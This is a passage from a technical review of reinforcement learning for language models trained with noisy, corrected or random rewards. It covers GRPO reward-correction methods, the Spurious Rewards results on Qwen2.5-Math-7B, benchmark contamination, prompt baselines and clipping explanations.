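| 50% | 4 | 35.5% | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

Gupta and Joshi summarise this work as showing that group-level flips of up to 15% keep the best score within 2 points of the clean run. In the current version of the paper, the averages stay within 1 point up to a flip rate of 20%, but the intervals allow losses of around 3 points, and Plesner and colleagues say their data do not establish a safe threshold. The intervals also reflect only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so a different set of problems would add uncertainty.

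More runs reversed one comparison between model sizes. In the original runs, Qwen3 4B seemed to do better than the 8B model when 40% of groups were flipped, with a best score of 80.4% against 76.9%. After more runs, the 8B model's average rose to 81.7%, which put it ahead of the 4B model.

Ordinary training settings can matter more than moderate noise. Plesner and colleagues lowered top-p from 1.00 to 0.95, which excluded the least likely tokens from sampling. Qwen3 8B's best score with clean rewards then fell from 90.0% to 82.9%. Flipping the rewards in 30% of the groups reduced the best score by only about 2 points.

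The damage at 40% noise also depends on the metric. The best pass@1, which here requires a program to pass all three tests, fell from 81.4% to 75.6%. The best pass@16 was 89.4% with or without noise. Over two runs per setting, noisy training seems to have left the model less reliable without reducing the number of problems it could solve in 16 attempts.

Format also complicates these results. Qwen3 8B started at 48.7%, and many of its early responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The flips didn't change the penalty for a missing code block, so even at a flip rate of 50%, the policy could still learn to finish its responses.

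In an exploratory run with independent group-level errors, Plesner and colleagues set both error rates to 50%, which made J zero. The best score was still 78.1%, 29 points above the starting model, compared with a gain of 41 points from clean training. Much of the improvement on this benchmark may therefore have required no information about whether the code worked, although the 78.1% is a peak from a single random seed and may be lucky.

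Two smaller checks went beyond these models and this task. On GPQA, Qwen3 8B rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with 30% of groups flipped. These were single runs with a different update rule. On MBPP, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 65.8% with clean rewards and between 64.3% and 67.8% with various amounts of noise. It then lost much of its gain in both clean and noisy runs, so noise alone does not explain Llama's instability in these experiments.

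### Separate flips and larger losses

Rad and colleagues found much less tolerance for noise when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python. As the theory predicts, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But when noise lowered J to 0.3, the model kept only about 3 of the 8 points it had gained with clean rewards if all the errors were false negatives, and about 2 if they were all false positives.

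El Mansouri and colleagues report the widest range of losses. They flipped each reward independently in mathematics and coding tasks, and Gupta and Joshi put the loss at 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. These runs had a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, both of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score. They also had no clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points.

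Clipping may help because a mistaken reward can produce a very large advantage, particularly when it is the only reward in its group. Without clipping, one such mistake can change the policy a lot before later rollouts correct it. The larger losses therefore don't measure the effect of random errors alone.

### Why the losses differ

J does not predict the size of the loss across these studies. The next table compares the gains from noisy and clean training. The comparison is approximate because the scores are peaks for Lv and colleagues and late averages for Plesner and colleagues.

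| Study | J | Start | Clean | Noisy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 4.8% | 75.9% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 0.2 | 48.7% | 89.0% | 80.6% | 79% |
| Rad and colleagues, false negatives | 0.3 | 12.8% | 20.8% | 16.0% | 40% |
| Rad and colleagues, false positives | 0.3 | 12.8% | 20.8% | 14.6% | 23% |

Rad and colleagues had the most informative verifier of the three but kept the smallest share of the gain, likely in part because the models had different things to learn. In the first two studies, much of the improvement seems to have come from presenting answers properly, finishing them in time and using abilities the model already had. A weak signal is enough to teach these changes because they help on nearly every problem. Rad and colleagues' clean run gained only 8 points, and more of that gain may have depended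 on telling working programs from broken ones.

The experiments in the first two rows also flipped rewards for whole questions or groups, while Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues corrupted each rollout separately. Plesner and colleagues' comparison suggests that separate errors do more damage at the same error rate, but the extra damage was only 3 or 4 points, which is too little to explain the whole difference in results.

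Repeating problems can also help, because independent errors can average out. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, and each problem came up about 33 times over 260 steps of 48 problems. At a flip rate of 40%, some encounters pushed the policy in the wrong direction, but the correct rewards could outweigh them over the whole run. Errors would not average out this way if the verifier made the same mistakes each time.

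Lv and colleagues' model could not benefit from repetition in this way, because 150 steps of 128 questions cover about a third of the 57,000 problems, each only once. Errors could still average out across different questions, but only for lessons those questions share. This fits the idea that the model was learning general habits more than solutions to particular problems.

### Correcting the reward

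A developer who knows the error rates can try to remove their effect from the update. Cai and colleagues developed two methods for this, adapting ideas from research on mislabelled training data.

The first is the backward correction. It comes from solving the formula for the expected reward, ρ₊ + Jr*, for the true reward r*:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho_+}{J}$$

Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1 and the false-negative rate, ρ₋, is 0.3, so J is 0.6. The correction turns a reward of 1 into (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5 and a reward of 0 into (0 − 0.1)/0.6 = −0.17. A correct answer gets 1.5 with 70% probability and −0.17 with 30% probability, for an average of 1.05 − 0.05 = 1. A wrong answer gets 1.5 with 10% probability and −0.17 with 90% probability, for an average of 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. These averages equal the true rewards.

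Standard GRPO cancels this correction because ρ₊ and J drop out of the normalized advantage. If a group's original rewards have mean m and standard deviation s, then

$$\frac{(\tilde r-\rho_+)/J-(m-\rho_+)/J}{s/J}=\frac{\tilde r-m}{s}$$

With three rewards in a group of eight, the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77 either way.

The correction therefore has to act after the normalization or replace part of it. Cai and colleagues pass the corrected values directly into the GRPO objective. El Mansouri and colleagues instead normalize by the estimated clean standard deviation. In the example, three rewards out of eight imply a true success rate of (0.375 − 0.1)/0.6, or about 46%. The clean standard deviation is 0.498, and the advantages become +2.09 and −1.25.

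Both numbers are 1.62 times their original size. The correction makes the update larger but does not show which of the three rewards might be wrong. When rewards are only 0 or 1, this method can change how much each problem contributes to training, but not the ranking of the answers within a group.

This correction can amplify mistakes. If only one of the eight answers gets a reward, the implied success rate is about 4%, and the rewarded answer's advantage rises from 2.65 to 7.30. With these error rates and a true success rate of 4%, that answer has about a 77% chance of being wrong. The correction is still right on average over many groups, but a single group can push the policy hard in the wrong direction. A developer would need large samples, a pooled estimate or some limit on the correction.

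### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues' second method avoids division by J and requires only the false-negative rate, ρ₋. It replaces advantages with weights of ρ₋ for rewarded answers and ρ₋ − 1 for unrewarded ones. If the false-negative rate is 0.3, the weights are +0.3 and −0.7.

A correct answer gets an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. With the false-positive rate still at 0.1, a wrong answer gets 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, or −J. On average, the update therefore makes wrong answers less likely without directly changing correct ones. Correct answers still become more likely, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected update is J times the clean one, so it has the right direction.

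The two weights are the noisy reward minus the constant 1 − ρ₋. Under the same assumptions, subtracting any other constant would give the same average update, because adding the same weight to every answer has no effect on average. An inaccurate estimate of ρ₋ therefore doesn't change the average update, but the formula alone also can't explain why forward correction should beat uncorrected rewards. Its advantage in practice may come from the size and variability of the updates, their interaction with clipping, or the absence of group normalization. Comparing it with uncorrected rewards that use a different constant and no normalization would help separate these explanations.

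Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, the small model that rechecks rejections. Suppose a rule checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 10 out of a sample of 60 rejections. At that rate, 100 of the 600 rejections are false negatives. If all 400 accepted answers are correct, there are 500 correct answers in total, and the false-negative rate is 100/500, or 20%. Cai and colleagues then smooth this estimate over successive steps. The method suits rule checkers that rarely accept wrong answers, but it would be misleading for a lenient judge. TinyV's mistakes also affect the estimate.

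### Gains from correction

Cai and colleagues tested both corrections on three small models and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using six mathematics benchmarks and five random seeds. Under artificial noise, both outperformed uncorrected training and nearly matched training on clean rewards. The forward correction was more stable under heavy noise. They also report gains with real verifier errors, where forward correction with the estimated false-negative rate again nearly matched training on clean rewards.

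Mathematics scores may understate the harm from leaving noise uncorrected. Gupta and Joshi cite the same study as finding that Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with noisy rewards. Few of the other experiments measured abilities outside the training task, so it isn't clear how common such losses are.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested their version of the backward correction with existing reward models, whose error rates they estimated from data. The correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and up to 1.5 points in code over training with the same reward models uncorrected. In a test with artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction scored higher than the same model trained on clean rewards. Removing noise cannot by itself explain that result. The researchers suggest that the method may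 also act as regularization, which limits overfitting, but the difference could also be variation between runs.

Estimating error rates for a real verifier is harder than setting them in an experiment. For one reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, El Mansouri and colleagues measured false positives on artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to reject than the mistakes a policy makes in training. Cai and colleagues show that when error rates vary between answers, a correction based on average rates leaves some bias, though they still found improvements in tests with such errors. Neither method can repair a wrong answer key, because the correction only rescales or shifts the rewards, so the wrong answer still gets the higher reward.

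## Do random rewards improve reasoning?

A reward decided by coin toss has a J of zero, so in theory training on it should not make the policy more accurate, except by luck or through side effects such as clipping. Yet in June 2025 a team based mainly at the University of Washington reported that training on such rewards had raised a model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Another team has since reproduced the rise, but researchers disagree about whether the model reasons any better. It may only have learned to present its answers properly, or to recall problems it had seen before.

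### The Spurious Rewards experiment

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics, and varied the reward between runs. They trained on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems, using 64 problems per step, 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows its gain after 300 steps, in percentage points.

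| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the reference answer | +29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 | 76.5% |
| Wrong labels | Those that match its most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | +24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | Each answer with a probability of 50% | +21.4 | 70.8% |
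| Format | Any with something in the answer box | +13.8 | 63.2% |

The team sampled 64 responses to each problem from the untrained model and identified the most common answer. The wrong-label run used this answer as the label and included only problems where it did not match the reference. Some of those labels may still be right, because rule-based checkers reject some correct answers.

Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, and the new abstract repeats the gains of 29.1 and 21.4 points. The gain from the format reward has changed more. It was 16.4 points in an earlier version, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote in their critique of the study, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). The other gains in the table differ from that version by at most 0.6 points.

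Shao and colleagues also rewarded answers at random with a probability of 70%, 30% or 0.1%, and the model still gained 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one of the 1,024 rollouts in a step is rewarded. Nearly every group then produces no update, while the rewarded answer gets a large advantage whether or not it is correct. At a probability of zero, the model didn't change. The researchers attribute the effect to clipping, which they argue favours whatever the model already tends to write.

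### Other models and newer problems

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models, which tests whether random rewards improve reasoning in general. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, gained clearly from every reward except the random one. This fits the result of Lv and colleagues, whose Qwen2.5-7B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for half of the questions.

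The other six models came from Meta's Llama family and the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo family. Spurious rewards nearly always left their scores about the same or lowered them. Only correct rewards substantially improved the OLMo models.

The effect also shrank on newer problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards, 10.3 from the format reward, and 10.2 each from wrong labels and random rewards. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release, correct rewards clearly helped most. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and even 4.5 points is little more than one problem. Shao and colleagues suggest that the 2025 problems are less like the material Qwen learned from. The same pattern would appear if the 2024 problems had been in Qwen's training data.

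### Reasoning in code

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program as part of its solution and predicts the program's output, even though no software runs the code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a few lines of code, gave the output as 10.816653826391969 and then worked out the exact form, 3√13.

Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Before training, it appeared in 65.0% of the model's answers to MATH-500. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. (A table in the paper has 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

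With most of the rewards, training raised the share of answers containing code to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, the share rose more slowly, to 95.6%. Correct rewards also raised the share at first, but it then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

The rise in code use from 65.0% to 95.6% could account for roughly 10 of the 21.4 points gained. This estimate assumes that answers with code stayed correct 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0% of the time, which would lift the overall score to 59.5%. Shao and colleagues found a similar share. Averaged over the rewards that changed the model's behavior, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. Neither figure proves that code caused the improvement, since the model may have become better at those problems in other ways.

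The team therefore tried to change the habit directly by forcing every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Rewarding every response that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, at least as much as the prompt did. Egashira and colleagues' verifier used the same rule, but training with it ruined their model's arithmetic, so the effect of such a reward depends on whether the code helps with the task.

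Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, was less accurate when it wrote code. Before training, it wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those were correct, compared with 61.5% of its answers in words. Of its gain from training, 93.9% came from problems on which it stopped using code. If random rewards strengthen existing habits, they would have strengthened its habit of writing code, which may be why they didn't help it.

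Code explains only part of the gains. In another test, a response earned a reward only if it met the original condition and did not contain the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the team expected. But wrong labels still gave the same gain on MATH-500, and a smaller one on AMC and AIME. Shao and colleagues suspect that other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition, also contributed. When they rewarded responses in which no string appeared more than 10 times, both Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and AMC, while other models gained little or got worse.

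### Has the model seen the problems before?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the rise in Qwen's MATH-500 scores with both random rewards and wrong labels. They again found little or no benefit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They considered two explanations for the difference. Qwen might be so good at mathematics that even a noisy update helps it, or its training data might have included the benchmark.

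Researchers tested for contamination by cutting each problem short and letting the model continue the text. One prompt read "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, asking whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question, about divisors.

The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

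| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.60% | 3.80% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.17% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.00% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.37% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Some endings are easy to guess, and the Llama column shows roughly how often. Guessing can't explain a gap of 50 points on MATH-500, or the drop to zero on newer problems. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text. That is higher than the 49.4% Shao and colleagues measured on complete problems, although Wu and colleagues used no chat template and accepted any response containing the right answer.

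These tests make it very likely that Qwen's training data included many MATH-500 problems, but they don't show that memorization produced the gains from random rewards. Qwen2.5-7B could also complete 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems and 33.7% of the AMC problems, yet it had no clear gain from random rewards. Contamination alone therefore isn't enough to produce the effect.

Qwen's code reasoning may also rely partly on memory. Wu and colleagues found valid Python in some of its answers to incomplete problems, and they suggest that its training data included benchmark problems with worked solutions. When Shao and colleagues asked Qwen for 999 in base six, it wrote a program but gave the output as 4323 instead of 4343. When they changed 999 to 1000, it wrote a similar program and got the answer right. When they instead asked it to express a quantity of 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5,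 it solved the problem in words, without code. In these few examples, familiar wording seems to trigger a method that the model can apply to new numbers.

### Training on new arithmetic

Wu and colleagues then built a benchmark, RandomCalculation, that Qwen could not have seen. A program generates its arithmetic expressions from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from their fractions, squares and cubes. The benchmark has 20 sets of 1,000 problems, ranging from 1 to 20 calculation steps. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems from the 5-step set and, in separate runs, on 700 from the 10-step set. They used the other 300 problems in both sets for testing.

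The answers are often long decimals, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. For the correct reward, the team instead used a score between 0 and 1. If a is the model's answer and b is the reference answer, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula penalizes both the absolute and the relative error. With a reference of 200, an answer of 200.5 earns about 0.75, an answer of 210 earns about 0.48, and an answer of 1,000 earns nothing.

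With this reward, the model improved steadily. Its average score passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, which suggests that training did more than make it consistent. Random rewards and wrong labels made training unstable and produced at most a small improvement on the 5-step problems, which faded on the 10-step problems. Wu and colleagues attribute this small improvement to learning the answer format. Inverted rewards, which reward only incorrect answers, quickly destroyed the model's performance.

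Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, but even correct rewards didn't raise it above its own best-of-16 score. Wu and colleagues accept that Qwen is stronger at mathematics, but argue that this can't explain the gains on MATH-500, because Qwen's ability should have helped it on new problems too.

That argument is weakened by the fact that RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. A competition problem often has several possible methods, and a model can gain by choosing a better one. A long calculation offers less choice of method, and writing Python without running it doesn't make the arithmetic easier. So if random rewards only strengthen a useful habit, they could fail on RandomCalculation even if MATH-500 weren't contaminated. The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve calculation, but it can't establish whether the gains on MATH-500 come from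 memorized problems or useful habits.

Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after training using ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on random rewards, the overlap was 0.601 on MATH-500 and 0.251 on 10-step arithmetic. They took the higher overlap as a sign that the model was retrieving memorized answers. But two solutions to the same word problem will share much of their wording even without memorization, while two attempts at a long calculation can differ in nearly every number after the first mistake.

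### How a low starting score creates a gain

Gains are measured from the score before training, so a prompt format that lowers that score can make the gain look larger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, trained to continue text but not to hold conversations. Wu and colleagues found that its score on MATH-500 fell sharply when they used the official chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it had reached before training when no template was used.

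Chandak and colleagues raised the same problem with seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores than Qwen's own publications or standardized evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did under a proper evaluation. Better prompts, more careful extraction of answers, recommended sampling settings or a few worked examples can all raise a score without changing the model.

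Their comparison has a weakness of its own. It sets a starting score from one evaluation against a final score from another, and a better evaluation might have raised the final score as well. A fair test has to use the same prompt before and after training. Shao and colleagues did this with five prompts, and the untrained model's score varied by almost 20 points:

| Prompt | Untrained score | Readable answers | Implied gain, random rewards | Implied gain, correct rewards |
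|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| Sober | 61.6% | 93.1% | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 2.0 | 9.7 |

The last two columns are calculated, not measured, and assume that the trained models would score 70.8% and 78.5% with any prompt. This assumption is safest for the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts, which Shao and colleagues found led to similar scores after training.

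Random rewards provide 74% of the gain from correct rewards with the default prompt, but only about half with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, which gives a better baseline.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, examines a prompt of filler text unrelated to mathematics. With this prompt, the untrained model scored 19.4 points higher than with the default prompt, which brought it to within 2 points of the score that random rewards produced. Other arbitrary prompts didn't always help, so finding this one was partly luck.

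Part of the low starting score comes from formatting. With the default prompt, the evaluation software could read 78.9% of the answers. If the unreadable answers had been correct as often as the readable ones, the model would have scored 62.6%, close to the 63.2% it reached after training on the format reward. But formatting doesn't explain everything, because the filler text raised the score by 19.4 points while making only 5% more of the answers readable than the default prompt did.

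### Replies and later results

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to the contamination account. It reports that random rewards can also improve Llama models and QwQ, another model family from Alibaba, and concludes that contamination alone can't explain the effect. A gain in Llama models would be hard to attribute to memorization, since Llama-3.1-8B could complete hardly any of the MATH-500 problems.

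However, Chen and colleagues also relied mainly on MATH-500, so their results extend the effect to less contaminated models but not to new problems. Some of their models were also distilled (trained on another model's responses), so they could have learned benchmark problems that the original Llama had not.

On problems known to be new, the reported gains are small, with at most a few points on AIME 2025 and an unstable improvement on 5-step arithmetic. Not every team has found gains, even on older benchmarks. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found, according to Chen and colleagues, that training on random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. They attributed the gains others had reported to quirks of the training algorithm and the evaluations.

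A later study, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), supports the memory explanation by identifying layers that its researchers believe switch the model from reasoning to recall. But the study treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes much of what the study would need to prove, because a model can also start getting a question right by putting its answer in the box or choosing a better method.

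Shao and colleagues have become more cautious. In June 2025 they suggested that training must somehow bring out useful reasoning that the model had learned earlier. In the version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they write that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They still attribute the gains to existing habits such as code reasoning, while Wu and colleagues attribute them to memorized problems. Neither team now claims that the model learned to solve new kinds of problem.

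### What survives

Random rewards can make Qwen2.5-Math-7B score much higher on MATH-500 with its default prompt. The evidence that they improve its reasoning is weak, because changing the prompt alone produces most of the gain and little of it carries over to new problems. The evidence is much stronger for correct rewards, which led to clearly higher scores on AIME 2025 and, on new arithmetic problems, raised the model's performance above its own best attempts.

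A 20-point gain on MATH-500 with a Qwen model is weak evidence that a new training method works if random rewards can produce the same gain. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. They tested two published methods, one that trains on majority votes and one that trains on a single example, and found that both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others.

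Researchers don't yet know how much of the random-reward gain comes from memory and how much from better habits. One test would be to split MATH-500 into problems that Qwen can complete from a fragment and problems that it can't, then compare the gains on each, using a good prompt both before and after training. If memory is the main cause, the gain should nearly disappear on the problems that Qwen can't complete.

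## How can a reward with no information about correctness change a model's accuracy?

Random rewards carry no information about whether an answer is correct, so any gain from them has to come from the training algorithm, chance or the model itself. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the gains on MATH-500, but none fits all the results. One is a bias in GRPO's clipping rule. Another is that misplaced rewards do less damage to stronger models. A third is that training brings out benchmark answers the model has memorized, and the most recent is that it brings out abilities the model has but doesn't yet use.

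### Why random rewards should cancel out

Random rewards mostly go to whatever the model does most often, but this doesn't explain why they help, because most of the unrewarded answers show the same behavior. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code, so code should appear in about 65% of both the rewarded and the unrewarded answers. GRPO makes the rewarded answers more likely and the unrewarded ones less likely, and Shao and colleagues point out that the two effects cancel. If a fair coin decides each reward, an answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one of the same size, so its average advantage is zero whatever it contains.

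The average advantage is also zero if the coin is biased. For example, if only one answer in a group of 16 is rewarded, its advantage is +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each. Every answer has the same one-in-16 chance of getting the reward, so its average advantage is zero. Oertell and colleagues explain that every policy earns the same reward on average when rewards are random, so no change to the policy can increase that average.

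*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if coin-toss rewards don't depend on the question, the answer or anything earlier in training, replacing the answer key with any other would not change the training run at all.

With random rewards, individual updates still push the policy about as hard as in ordinary training, but in no particular direction. Chen and colleagues derive a formula that gives an average advantage size of 0.97 for a group of 16 answers. Correct rewards would give an average of 1.0 if half of the answers were right.

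That leaves three ways for accuracy to change. Clipping can prevent the pushes from cancelling. A single run can drift far by chance. Even the average accuracy over many runs can change, because a step in one direction can raise accuracy by more than the opposite step lowers it.

For example, suppose a model uses a helpful method 10% of the time, and random updates move the log-odds of using it up or down by 2 with equal probability. An increase raises its use to 45% and a decrease lowers it to 1.5%, so the average rises to 23%. Starting from 90%, the same updates would lower the average to 77%. The equations for random errors omit this effect because it is negligible for a small step, but it can build up over hundreds of steps.

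### How clipping could favour old habits

Training software often makes several updates from one batch of sampled answers. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that wrote the answers, so clipping can take effect. With a limit of 20%, rewarded answers stop raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its original value, and unrewarded answers stop lowering it once it falls to 0.8 times.

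With random rewards, the updates that raise a token's probability and those that lower it cancel on average while the probability stays within the clipping limits. Above the upper limit, only the updates that lower it remain, and below the lower limit, only those that raise it do. Clipping therefore tends to move the probability back toward its value at the start of the batch.

The upper limit affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never loses its upward pushes, and neither does any other token that starts above 0.833. It can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68, and then clipping favours pushing it back up. A token at 0.02 loses its upward pushes at 0.024. Over many updates, the policy should write more of what it was already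 likely to write.

This would help only if the model's habits were good. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by Spurious Rewards co-author Nathan Lambert, makes this point about Qwen's code reasoning, a helpful habit that most other models lack.

### What happens without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. They disabled it in the code, enlarged each update to use the whole batch of rollouts, and shrank the batch to fit a single update. The last two methods keep the clipping rule but make only one update per batch, so no token reaches a clipping limit.

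Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve accuracy over 650 steps. Results varied widely with the random seed, and some runs reached high scores. In June 2025, the researchers offered clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to later work. The abstract of the February 2026 version presents clipping as the explanation.

Oertell and colleagues found supporting evidence by comparing training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the average reward closely and don't use clipping, left accuracy flat with random rewards and raised it with correct ones. PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, changed accuracy considerably even with random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

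In another experiment, GRPO chose between two options with equal average rewards, with no language model involved. It drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while a simpler algorithm without clipping didn't. The clipping explanation predicts this bias. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is an unlikely cause, because random rewards have an average advantage of zero with or without it. But a bias towards likely choices alone can't explain why one language-model run improved and another got worse.

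Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained the same model on the same problems, with settings based on those of Shao and colleagues, and ran several trials with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it.

They also estimated how much clipping could matter. In their runs, it affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They split GRPO's objective into the part that would exist without clipping and the correction added by the upper clipping limit. With their settings, the unclipped part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

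This ratio is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it seems. The larger part pushes in a random direction at each update, so its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while the effect of a correction that always pushes the same way grows in direct proportion. If the ratio were exactly 17, the two effects would be equal after 17², or 289, updates. The real ratio may be much higher and the correction may not be steady, so this calculation doesn't show that the clipping explanation is right. But the training runs are better evidence against it than the bound.

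### Why greater certainty is not enough

Chen and colleagues think clipping affects a policy's entropy but does not directly affect its accuracy. Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses and low when it concentrates on a few. In their runs with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

An earlier formula predicts no change in entropy, because random advantages are uncorrelated with how likely an answer was. Chen and colleagues calculated the next, smaller term. For a policy with two possible answers and no clipping, they found that average entropy falls if the likelier answer has a probability below 82.4% and rises if it is above that. Random updates tend to push nearly equal probabilities apart, but on average they bring very unequal probabilities closer together.

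Accuracy improved whether or not entropy fell, which is evidence against the idea that random rewards work by making the model more certain. Clipping did matter for stability, though. Without it, the MATH-500 accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 as the model's updates grew out of control.

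Certainty also doesn't help if the model is certain of the wrong answer. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are harder than the original training set, its accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data and improved little. The stronger models R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B improved early in training on the same problems.

### Do random rewards harm stronger models less?

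To explain this difference, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the correct training signal random rewards destroy. Suppose a group contains G answers, of which n are correct. With true rewards, each correct answer ends up 1 − n/G above the group mean, for a total of n(1 − n/G). With fair coin tosses, the total for the correct answers averages zero. The expected damage is the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = n\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)$$

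In a group of 16 answers, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct, 3 when 12 are correct, and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models lose less and are therefore more likely to improve.

But the formula is symmetric, so it gives as low an expected damage for very weak models as for very strong ones. A model with only two correct answers out of 16 also has an expected damage of 1.75, because true rewards would have given those two answers only a small total signal to lose. The formula also measures the loss relative to training with correct rewards, rather than any gain over no training. Whatever the value of n, the damage equals the entire signal from correct rewards, so the average push towards correct answers is zero.

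Chen and colleagues add that when more than half of the answers are correct, a larger share of the damage comes from groups in which false negatives outnumber false positives. So fewer wrong answers get rewards, but the unrewarded correct answers become less likely, which cancels the benefit on average.

The formula is more useful for explaining how much accuracy fluctuates. Chen and colleagues observed smoother training in models with accuracy near 70% than in those near 50%. They calculate that the variance of the damage is n(G − n)/4G, which is largest when half of the answers are correct. But moving from 50% to 70% lowers the standard deviation by only 8%, so something else probably contributed to the smoother curves.

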